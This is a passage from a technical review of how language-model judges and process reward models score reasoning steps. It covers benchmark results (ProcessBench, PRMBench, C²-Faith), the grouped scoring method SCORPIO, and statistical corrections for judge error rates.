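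Skywork's model also shows that a decision threshold can transfer poorly to harder problems. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best score on GSM8K, and the model then accepted 31.9% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. A threshold chosen for OlympiadBench raised that share to 48.1%, but the model's score on the benchmark rose only from 22.9 to 27.1, so its main weakness was in telling correct steps from wrong ones.

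### Does ProcessBench still separate models?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the benchmark's maximum. Judging by published results, ProcessBench is not saturated. In 2024, o1-mini led the next prompted judge by 16 points, and trained models still differ widely. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) reported 69.5 for its own 7-billion-parameter model and 73.5 for a Qwen model of the same size. The model trained in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* beat a prompted judge by 8 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench.

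The best results have changed surprisingly little. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, an older Qwen process reward model still had the highest overall score in the comparison. *GPRM*, from November 2026, still uses 2024 figures for its prompted judges, among which o1-mini scores highest.

ProcessBench scores for the strongest current models don't seem to have been published. These models are much better at maths than o1-mini, so they may score close to the highest achievable mark. If so, ProcessBench may no longer distinguish between the best judges, although it clearly distinguishes between weaker ones. The highest achievable mark is probably somewhat below 100 because some labels are uncertain. For flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the first three annotators all agreed in only 47.8% of the cases that Zheng and colleagues kept.

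Newer benchmarks extend the same task beyond maths. *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers logic and science, and *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests 20 models, including GPT-5.2, on finding the first bad step in the work of agents that use software tools.

### Planted errors and the lean towards "correct"

*PRMBench* asks for a verdict on every step. It has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps. The researchers took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to include a particular kind of fault. Volunteers checked a tenth of the results and found more than 92% of the changes valid. There are nine categories:

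- Two concern wasted effort: redundant steps and circular reasoning.
- Four concern false or inconsistent claims: a claim that contradicts known facts, a conflict between steps, a rule that doesn't apply in this setting, and a false claim made with great confidence.
- Two concern details: a missing condition and a subtly altered statement that looks right.
- The last has no faults. It consists of 165 correct solutions that take different routes to an answer.

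The score averages two F1 values, one for recognising sound steps and one for recognising faulty ones. People scored 83.8 on a sample, and the best models scored 68.8. *PRMBench* concludes that process reward models often favour "correct", and that prompted judges do so less strongly:

| Model | Sound steps accepted | Faulty steps caught | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 66.8 |
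| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 89.0% | 49.8% | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 96.9% | 15.9% | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (trained) | 93.8% | 38.7% | 68.2 |
| ReasonEval-7B (trained) | 95.5% | 21.2% | 60.1 |

Whether GPT-4o leans harsh or lenient depends on how the lean is defined. On average, about 84 of every 100 steps are sound. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o would call only about 76 of the 100 correct, so by this count it is slightly harsh. It would reject about 14 sound steps and 9 faulty ones, so most of its rejections would be wrong.

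Many of these false rejections may do little harm in a search. GPT-4o scored 99.2 on the 165 solutions without faults, so it must have accepted nearly every step in them. Its false rejections therefore came almost entirely from solutions with a planted fault. Some of the rejected steps presumably came after the fault, and a search that had already dropped the solution would never reach them.

Judges' accuracy also depends on the kind of fault. In the solutions with redundant steps, GPT-4o caught 70.4% of the faulty steps but accepted only 66.5% of the good ones. Qwen's trained model with 7 billion parameters accepted 98.0% of the good steps but caught only 3.5% of the faulty ones. A redundant step can be correct, so training a model to recognise correctness does little to make it reject such steps.

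### Do demonstrations change a step judge's scores?

*PRMBench* normally gives prompted judges two demonstrations, mainly to show them the output format. The researchers also ran three judges with one demonstration and with none:

| Judge | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1 | 68.2 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.3 | 64.9 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 67.8 | 67.8 | 68.8 |

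The second demonstration lowered GPT-4o's score slightly and raised the scores of both Gemini models. Step judges evidently perform close to their best on this task without demonstrations.

The test did not vary the verdicts in the demonstrations, and its combined score can hide a change in harshness. Suppose a new prompt makes a judge harsher, so that it rejects 17% of sound steps instead of 12% and catches 58% of faulty ones instead of 49%. Its ability to tell sound steps from faulty ones, as measured by *d*′ from signal detection theory, stays the same. With the benchmark's mix of steps, the score would drop from about 67.5 to 66.7, even though false rejections rose by two-fifths. The second demonstration might have made GPT-4o less accurate, more lenient, or harsher by about this much.

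Adding examples also had small and mixed effects in tests of other kinds of judging. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which measures whether a judge can replace human annotators, used between 0 and 15 randomly chosen examples. In most cases, results changed little beyond three to five examples, but two Gemini models kept improving up to 15 on one dataset.

### False alarms on perfect chains

ProcessBench uses natural errors, which vary in kind and difficulty. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) instead starts with 450 chains from PRM800K in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step from the middle of each chain so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed. In one case, "5! = 120" became "4! = 24", which is true but doesn't fit the solution.

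They tested three judges in two ways. In the single-step test, the judge saw the chain up to the altered step and said whether that step followed. In the whole-chain test, it saw everything and had to name the first step that didn't follow, or report that all of them did. Running both tests on the original chains as well gave the rates of false rejection:

| Judge | Single step: errors caught | Single step: sound steps rejected | Whole chain: right step named | Whole chain: perfect chains rejected | Harmonic mean, whole chain |
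|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% | 53 |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% | 64 |

The last column applies the formula from ProcessBench to these figures. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors in the single-step test, but it was no better than GPT-4.1 at telling sound steps from unsound ones. Both have a *d*′ of about 2.15, compared with 2.7 for o4-mini, so DeepSeek-V3.1 caught more errors than GPT-4.1 because it was stricter.

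Of these tests, the single-step test is the closest to what a judge does in a search. If a search checked ten steps in a row and the judge's errors were independent, a sound chain would have a 33% chance of passing all ten checks with o4-mini as the judge and a 3% chance with DeepSeek-V3.1.

These rates may make the judges look worse than they are. Mittal and Arike's prompts gave the judges the steps but not the problem. Without it, a step that uses a number from the problem can seem unsupported, and the opening step has nothing to follow from. This could explain many of the false alarms on perfect chains, and including the problem would probably reduce them.

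When judges flagged an altered chain, between 76% and 81% of the steps they named were within two steps of the altered one. On average, they pointed 0.4 to 1.2 steps too early. A search that acts on a flag that comes too early drops the chain while it is still sound.

The altered steps that o4-mini wrongly accepted contained fewer mathematical symbols than those it caught. A vague sentence such as "now we can substitute" gives a judge less to check against earlier lines than an equation does.

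### Filling in what is missing

Judges can also be too lenient about gaps. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps from the perfect chains and asked the judges to rate from 0 to 4 how much of the necessary reasoning was present. With 70% deleted, the judges' average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.3, while GPT-4.1, which could also see the original chain and the deleted steps, gave an average of 2.2. This reference rating also comes from a language model, but all three judges gave higher average ratings than the reference at every level of deletion.

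Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, studied gaps in logical proofs. Each of their 900 problems gives a list of rules and facts in ordinary language and a conclusion with between 2 and 19 valid proofs. To check a model's proof, they have a language model translate each step into formal logic, and then a theorem prover called Prover9 tests whether the step follows from the premises it cites. They compared this method with ordinary judges that also had reference proofs to consult. The table shows how often each agreed with human annotators, who were co-authors of the paper:

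| Checker | Steps | Whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking mode | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with Prover9 | 98.8% | 95.2% |

The same DeepSeek model was far more reliable as a translator than as a judge. Wu and colleagues don't break the disagreements down into false acceptances and false rejections, but they give an example of each.

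In the false acceptance, the problem's premises included a rule that "operational" and "dispensers" together imply "controlled". A model's proof cited the two facts and concluded "controlled" without citing the rule. Prover9 rejected the step, but the judges accepted it, apparently supplying the rule themselves. Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose. The step is incomplete as a proof, but its conclusion was true, so a search that dropped the chain would have lost a good chain.

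The false rejection involved a valid step that combined several inferences. The step concluded that there was no infection because at least one of two conditions held and each ruled out an infection. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected the step as a judge, but when the same model translated it for Prover9, the prover confirmed it. A judge may therefore accept a gap that looks familiar and reject a valid shortcut that looks unfamiliar, and moving its threshold would reduce one error only by increasing the other.

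### Correct steps and promising chains

Most of these tests show the judge a finished solution, so it can use later steps as evidence about earlier ones. In a search, the later steps don't exist yet. The tests also mostly measure whether the judge can tell if a step is correct, not whether it can tell if the chain is worth continuing. Taking a 25-cent coin to pay exactly 30 cents, as in the earlier example, would count as a correct step. The Game of 24 experiments with simulated judges come closer to measuring how useful a judge is in a search.

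*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that finding wrong steps and choosing right answers are also different skills. In *PRMBench*, seven process reward models each chose one of eight answers to maths problems. Their benchmark scores had almost no correlation (−0.05) with their success at choosing. This is weak evidence of a conflict, because the models' success rates were all between 72.7% and 75.1%, and such small differences could easily be due to chance.

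Pala and colleagues tried to separate the two questions within one trained model. The model first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error or contradicts something earlier, then uses these predictions to score whether the step is both correct and useful. For training, they relied on a distinction in PRM800K, which labels a step "neutral" if it has no error but doesn't help much.

They also used their scorer to guide a search in which a small Qwen model proposed the steps. Average accuracy over six maths benchmarks was 48.3% with their scorer and 46.8% with the Qwen scorer that had beaten it by 4 points on ProcessBench. The 1.5-point difference is small, but the scorer that was better at finding first errors did not guide the search better.

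Their model also outscored that Qwen scorer on PRMBench, 67.7 to 65.5. That comparison is less reliable because PRMBench takes its solutions from PRM800K, which their model was trained on. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes such models from its own PRMBench results for this reason.

Some newer scorers are harder to use in a search because they rely on the finished solution. *GPRM* describes a model that checks whether a step is valid, whether it is still relevant to the problem and whether later steps make reasonable use of it. A search program must therefore extend each candidate step into a complete solution before scoring it, which adds computation to every score.

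## Repeated, joint and statistically corrected scoring

Most of the judges in those benchmarks saw one solution at a time. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCORPIO, a method that shows the judge several attempts at the same problem together and repeats the scoring with different groupings. The same model writes and judges the attempts. In most of the experiments, this was GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, or the smaller Qwen3.5-4B.

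### Random groups of four

The method ranks a pool of attempts in four steps:

1. Shuffle the attempts and divide them into groups of four.
2. Show the judge one group at a time and ask it to score each attempt from 1 to 10.
3. Shuffle again, form new groups and repeat the scoring.
4. Average each attempt's scores over all rounds and rank the attempts by their averages.

For 128 attempts and three rounds, this takes 96 calls to the judge. Scoring each attempt separately three times would take 384, though with shorter inputs.

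One contest problem shows why comparing attempts can help. The task is to find the smallest possible value of *xyz* for positive numbers *x*, *y* and *z* that satisfy three equations. The product can be 576 or 1/576, but a solver who assumes that all three numbers are greater than 1 finds only 576. Of 128 solutions by GPT-OSS-20B, 67 gave the same wrong answer and only 45 were right, so a majority vote would have failed. When given one of the wrong solutions alone, the judge scored it 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 trials. When the same solution was in random groups of four, the judge scored it 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 trials. In one of these groups, the judge detected that the answers differed, checked whether numbers below 1 were allowed, and found the faulty assumption.

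This kind of check depends on disagreement within the group. In this pool, a wrong solution would land in a group with no right one about 27% of the time. Larger groups make that less likely, but they give the judge more to compare at once. On programming problems, groups of eight led to more systematic ranking errors than smaller groups, so Buvanesh and colleagues chose groups of four.

### Will this attempt succeed if it continues?

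For partial chains, the judge is prompted to estimate the probability that each attempt will reach a correct final answer if the model continues it. A score of 10 means "almost certain", 5 means about 50%, and 1 means "almost no chance". The judge first compares the attempts and checks their key steps. It then considers whether any mistakes are recoverable, whether the method can reach the answer, and whether the model has enough tokens left to finish.

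The prompt also states that being incomplete is not a fault in itself. This might prevent some false rejections in which a judge treats "not yet proved" as "wrong", but Buvanesh and colleagues did not test the sentence's effect separately.

This prompt contains no demonstrations, so label skew can't affect the scores, but the other three attempts in the group could have a similar effect. A mediocre attempt may score higher beside three bad ones than beside three good ones. Forming new groups in every round makes it less likely that an attempt is repeatedly judged beside unusually good or bad ones.

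### Splitting the ranking error

Buvanesh and colleagues measure how well a judge ranks attempts by pairing each correct attempt at a problem with each incorrect attempt at the same problem. The *ranking error* is the share of pairs in which the incorrect attempt scores at least as high as the correct one. If there are no ties, it equals 1 minus the AUROC.

The scores vary from one run to the next, so a judge may rank the same pair correctly in one run and wrongly in another. Let *Z* be 1 if it ranks the pair wrongly and 0 if it ranks it correctly, and let *p* be the probability that *Z* is 1. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, *Z*² always equals *Z*, and the variance of *Z* is

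$$\operatorname{Var}(Z) = E[Z^2] - (E[Z])^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Rearranging this splits the probability of an error into two parts:

$$p = \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

| Probability of the wrong order | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Consistent scores are not necessarily good. A judge that orders a pair at random has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25. A judge that gets the pair wrong 90% of the time is more consistent, with a variance of 0.09, but its squared bias is 0.81.

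"Bias" here means a persistent tendency to rank a pair wrongly, not a general tendency to give low scores, which does not necessarily change the ranking.

### When averaging makes a wrong ranking more stable

Averaging several scores reduces their random variation but doesn't change the value around which they vary. Suppose two attempts have average scores one point apart, and each individual score varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores follow bell curves, the probability of ranking the pair wrongly depends on which attempt has the higher average:

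| Scores averaged | Correct attempt has the higher average | Incorrect attempt has the higher average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 64% |
| 4 | 24% | 76% |
| 16 | 8% | 92% |

Averaging corrects most of the errors in the first case. In the second case, it makes an error more likely, because the correct attempt's chance of coming out ahead by luck falls from 36% with a single score to 8% with an average of 16. Averaging improves the ranking overall only if the first kind of pair is more common than the second.

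It was more common in these experiments, but its benefit was limited. Doubling the number of rounds from 10 to 20 reduced the variance by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that it would make up 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds.

On contest maths and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was still 2 to 7 percentage points above that of the strongest alternative. On programming problems, all the methods reached about the same accuracy. Across the six combinations of model and task, accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below the share of problems that at least one of the 128 attempts solved.

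### Pruning every 2,048 tokens

Buvanesh and colleagues also used these scores in a search. The model starts up to 128 attempts and extends each by up to 2,048 tokens. The program sets aside any that are finished, and the judge scores the rest in groups of four over three rounds. The program then keeps the top 75%. After four such stages, the remaining attempts continue to the end without further pruning, and the judge scores all the finished solutions to choose an answer.

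If no attempt finishes early, the number of attempts falls from 128 to 96, 72, 54 and finally 41. All pruning happens within the first 8,192 tokens, though attempts may run to 64,000, so the judge has to make its forecasts early.

They compared this search with two others:

- DeepConf scores attempts by how confident the model was in the tokens it wrote. This needs no calls to a judge, so DeepConf started with up to 256 attempts to keep the total costs comparable.
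- ThinkPRM uses a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, which scores each partial chain separately.

On AIME 2024, a maths contest, SCORPIO and DeepConf reached similar peak accuracy with both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B. SCORPIO was 6 points ahead of ThinkPRM with Qwen3.5-4B. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, SCORPIO beat the stronger of the two alternatives by 10 points with GPT-OSS-20B and by 12 with Qwen3.5-4B. GPT-OSS-20B already solved most of the AIME problems in a single attempt, which left less room for better scores to improve its accuracy on that benchmark.

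The comparison on programming problems is somewhat unfair to ThinkPRM, which was trained on maths and whose original search scored steps more often than this one did. The methods also chose the final answer differently, so part of SCORPIO's lead may come from that choice rather than from better pruning. In another test, scoring partial chains three times instead of once raised final accuracy by 2 to 6 points across two models and three sets of problems, which suggests that these scores did matter.

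As in other searches that prune by rank, a uniformly harsh judge would prune the same attempts as a lenient one, except when scores tie at the bottom of the scale. Averaging makes such ties less likely because three scores from 1 to 10 have 28 possible averages, while three labels in Tree of Thoughts have ten possible combined values.

Keeping a fixed share can still remove a sound attempt that the judge wrongly ranks near the bottom. If an attempt's average score puts it in the lowest quarter, repeated scoring makes its removal more certain. A fixed share also forces the program to drop good attempts when most are good. If 90 of 100 attempts would succeed, at least 15 of the 25 it drops would have succeeded. That does little harm, because many other good attempts remain. Dropping a sound attempt is most dangerous on hard problems, where there may be only one or two.

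Dropping bad attempts can also help by itself. In another experiment, a model repeatedly combined solutions into new ones. Increasing the pool from 8 solutions to 128 lowered final accuracy on LiveCodeBench by 6 points. On one problem, a type of invalid reply spread from 5.8% of the pool to 40%. When the program kept only the half that SCORPIO ranked highest after each round, these replies almost disappeared and accuracy on that problem rose from 40% to 87%.

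### Stronger judges and different judges

The gap between the best available attempt and the chosen one also remains with a much stronger model. Gemini 3.1 Pro made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of practical tasks that models complete by typing commands into a computer. It then used SCORPIO to rank the attempts from summaries. Its accuracy levelled off about 9 percentage points below the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt. More rounds of scoring reduced the variance, but the bias stopped falling. The test used finished attempts, so it doesn't measure how often Gemini would prune a good partial chain.

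Using a different model as the judge can bring improvements that more scoring by the same judge can't. When GPT-OSS-20B judged solutions written by Qwen3.5-4B, the ranking error on contest maths was 0.07, compared with 0.17 when Qwen judged its own work. The accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on contest maths and from 57.0% to 71.6% on programming problems.

Much of this improvement may come from using a more capable judge. But judges of similar quality make different mistakes. On programming problems, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B had almost the same squared bias, yet they disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, with only Qwen right on 6.2% and only Gemma right on 7.7%. Combining their scores might therefore correct some errors that repeated scoring by either judge alone would not, although Buvanesh and colleagues did not try this.

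*CyclicJudge* (2026) similarly argues that scoring more items does not average out a judge's consistent harshness or leniency, but using several judges can. To save money, the paper rotates the judges among the items instead of having every judge score everything. This cancels the differences between judges in an overall average, but not a bias they all share. In a search, rotation could be unfair to individual attempts, because one scored by the harshest judge would get a lower score than an equally good one scored by another judge. Each attempt would need scores from the same set of judges.

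### Correcting an average pass rate

If a judge's error rates are known, a simple formula can correct its overall pass rate. Let *a* be the share of sound items that the judge accepts, *b* the share of unsound items that it accepts, and *θ* the true share of sound items. The share of all items that it accepts is then

$$p = a\theta + b(1-\theta)$$

Solving for *θ* gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-b}{a-b}$$

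*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends correcting a judge's acceptance rate for its errors, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of sound items and 10% of unsound ones, and it accepts half of a new collection. The estimated share of sound items is (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.7 − 0.1), or about 67%. This is consistent with the observed rate, since among 100 items the judge would accept about 47 of the 67 sound ones and 3 of the 33 unsound ones, for a total of 50.

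This judge's pass rate is lower than the true share of sound items when that share is above 25%. Below 25%, its false acceptances outnumber its false rejections, so the pass rate is too high. Since most reasoning steps are sound, such a judge would usually make a set of steps look worse than it is.

Like the correction that Jain and colleagues made with human labels, this one applies only to the average. In the example, 20 of the 50 rejected items are sound, but the formula doesn't identify which ones, so a search can't use it to restore pruned chains. The people running the search could still use it to detect that the judge rejects too much.

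To estimate *a* and *b*, people have to label some items that the judge has also scored. This adds uncertainty, which the formula magnifies because it divides by *a* − *b*. Suppose the judge has scored 1,000 items, and people have labelled another 100 sound and 100 unsound ones. With the rates above, the 95% margin of error for the corrected figure is about 12 percentage points. If people instead labelled 200 items drawn at random from the collection, an estimate using only the human labels would have a margin of about 6.5 points.

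Lee and colleagues work out that a judge that is equally accurate on sound and unsound items is worth using only if its accuracy is above about 85%, even with an unlimited number of judged items. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot replies is better, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

The correction doesn't require the labelled items to have the same share of sound items as the new collection. This is useful for reasoning steps, because harder problems lead to more errors. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that when the share changed, the correction's average error stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while the paper's own method was off by up to 14. However, the paper's method needed fewer labels for the same precision.

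*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the correction with a simpler one, prediction-powered inference. This method measures how far the judge's pass rate is from the true rate on the labelled items, then subtracts that difference from the judge's pass rate on the new items. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that it gives more precise estimates than the correction when samples are large. But Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased when the share of sound items differs between the labelled and new items.

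### When the error rates change

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new items as on the labelled ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example where this is false. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and Gemma was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when they came from Gemma, with *a* − *b* at 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

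| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the raw result worse, producing a confident result in the wrong direction. Using separate error rates avoided this mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference got the direction right but exaggerated the lead. Fiedler recommends measuring *a* − *b* for each model first, and making weaker claims if this difference is small or varies between models.

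Changing the examples in a judge's prompt can also change its error rates. With the first balanced set of examples, the judge in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment accepted 63% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones in NExT-QA. With mostly-yes examples, its overall acceptance rate rose to 86%. Correcting this 86% with the error rates from the balanced set would give an impossible estimate of more than 200% right answers. A smaller change in the error rates would be more dangerous, because the estimate could be wrong but still plausible. Anyone who changes the examples should therefore measure the error rates again, which only requires rerunning the judge on the items people have already labelled.

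Published uses of the correction have run into both problems. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that 48 labelled items for each version it compared were too few for a precise corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated how often different reviewers of the same scientific paper made similar points. Its judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. None of the labelled pairs came from two human reviewers, so the paper had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for such pairs.

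### Calibration within groups

A judge can be well calibrated overall and still be too harsh on one kind of step and too lenient on another. Suppose it gives a score of 0.7 to 100 steps, half of them calculations and half verbal arguments:

| Kind of step | Steps | Sound steps | Judge's score | Score that matches the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 50 | 45 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Verbal argument | 50 | 25 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
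| All | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | |

*Multicalibration* requires scores to match frequencies within many groups at once, including groups that overlap. Let *Y* be 1 for a sound item and 0 for an unsound one, and let *f* be its score. For every group *g* and every range of scores *I*, the condition is

$$\left|E\big[(Y-f)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{item in } g,\ f \in I\}\big]\right| \le \alpha\,\tau_g$$

The expression inside the bars is the average error, counting only items that are in the group and have a score in the range. The number *α* sets how much error is allowed, and *τ*<sub>g</sub> adjusts for the random variation expected in a group of that size.

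Contextual calibration with a fixed prompt and two labels can't change how steps rank, but multicalibration can. In the table, multicalibration would move the calculations above the verbal arguments, so a search could keep sound calculations that it would otherwise have dropped. This could help if skewed demonstrations made a judge harsher on some kinds of step than on others.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies the idea to judges that choose the better of two answers. The method uses the judge's stated confidence that the first answer is better. It also converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its content and takes the difference between the two lists. A program then uses the confidence scores and these differences to find patterns in the judge's errors and correct the scores.

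The paper proves that this limits the judge's average error in any group where the pattern of errors is visible in the numbers, even if nobody has named the group. If someone names a group in advance, such as pairs in which the first answer is longer, the limit does not depend on how well the numbers capture it. The guarantee is weaker for rare groups. All else equal, a group one-tenth the size has a limit about three times as high.

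Accuracy is guaranteed to rise only if the new scores are also far enough from 0.5 to outweigh the remaining calibration error on the pairs where the correction reverses the judge's choice.

The method needs human labels. The paper tested it on five collections of 709 to 73,900 labelled pairs, each time fitting the correction on four-fifths of the pairs and testing it on the rest. It looked at three known biases, in which a judge prefers an answer because of its position, its length, or because it came from a model in the judge's own family. Compared with the raw scores, the correction reduced the median calibration error by 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Accuracy rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average. It rose from 63% to 69% on the largest collection, but only from 79% to 81% on the smallest.

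All of these tests used pairwise judgments, and the paper leaves scoring single answers to future work. To use the method on partial chains, researchers would need a large set labeled for soundness or later success, and the judge would have to score each chain with the same prompt that the search will use.
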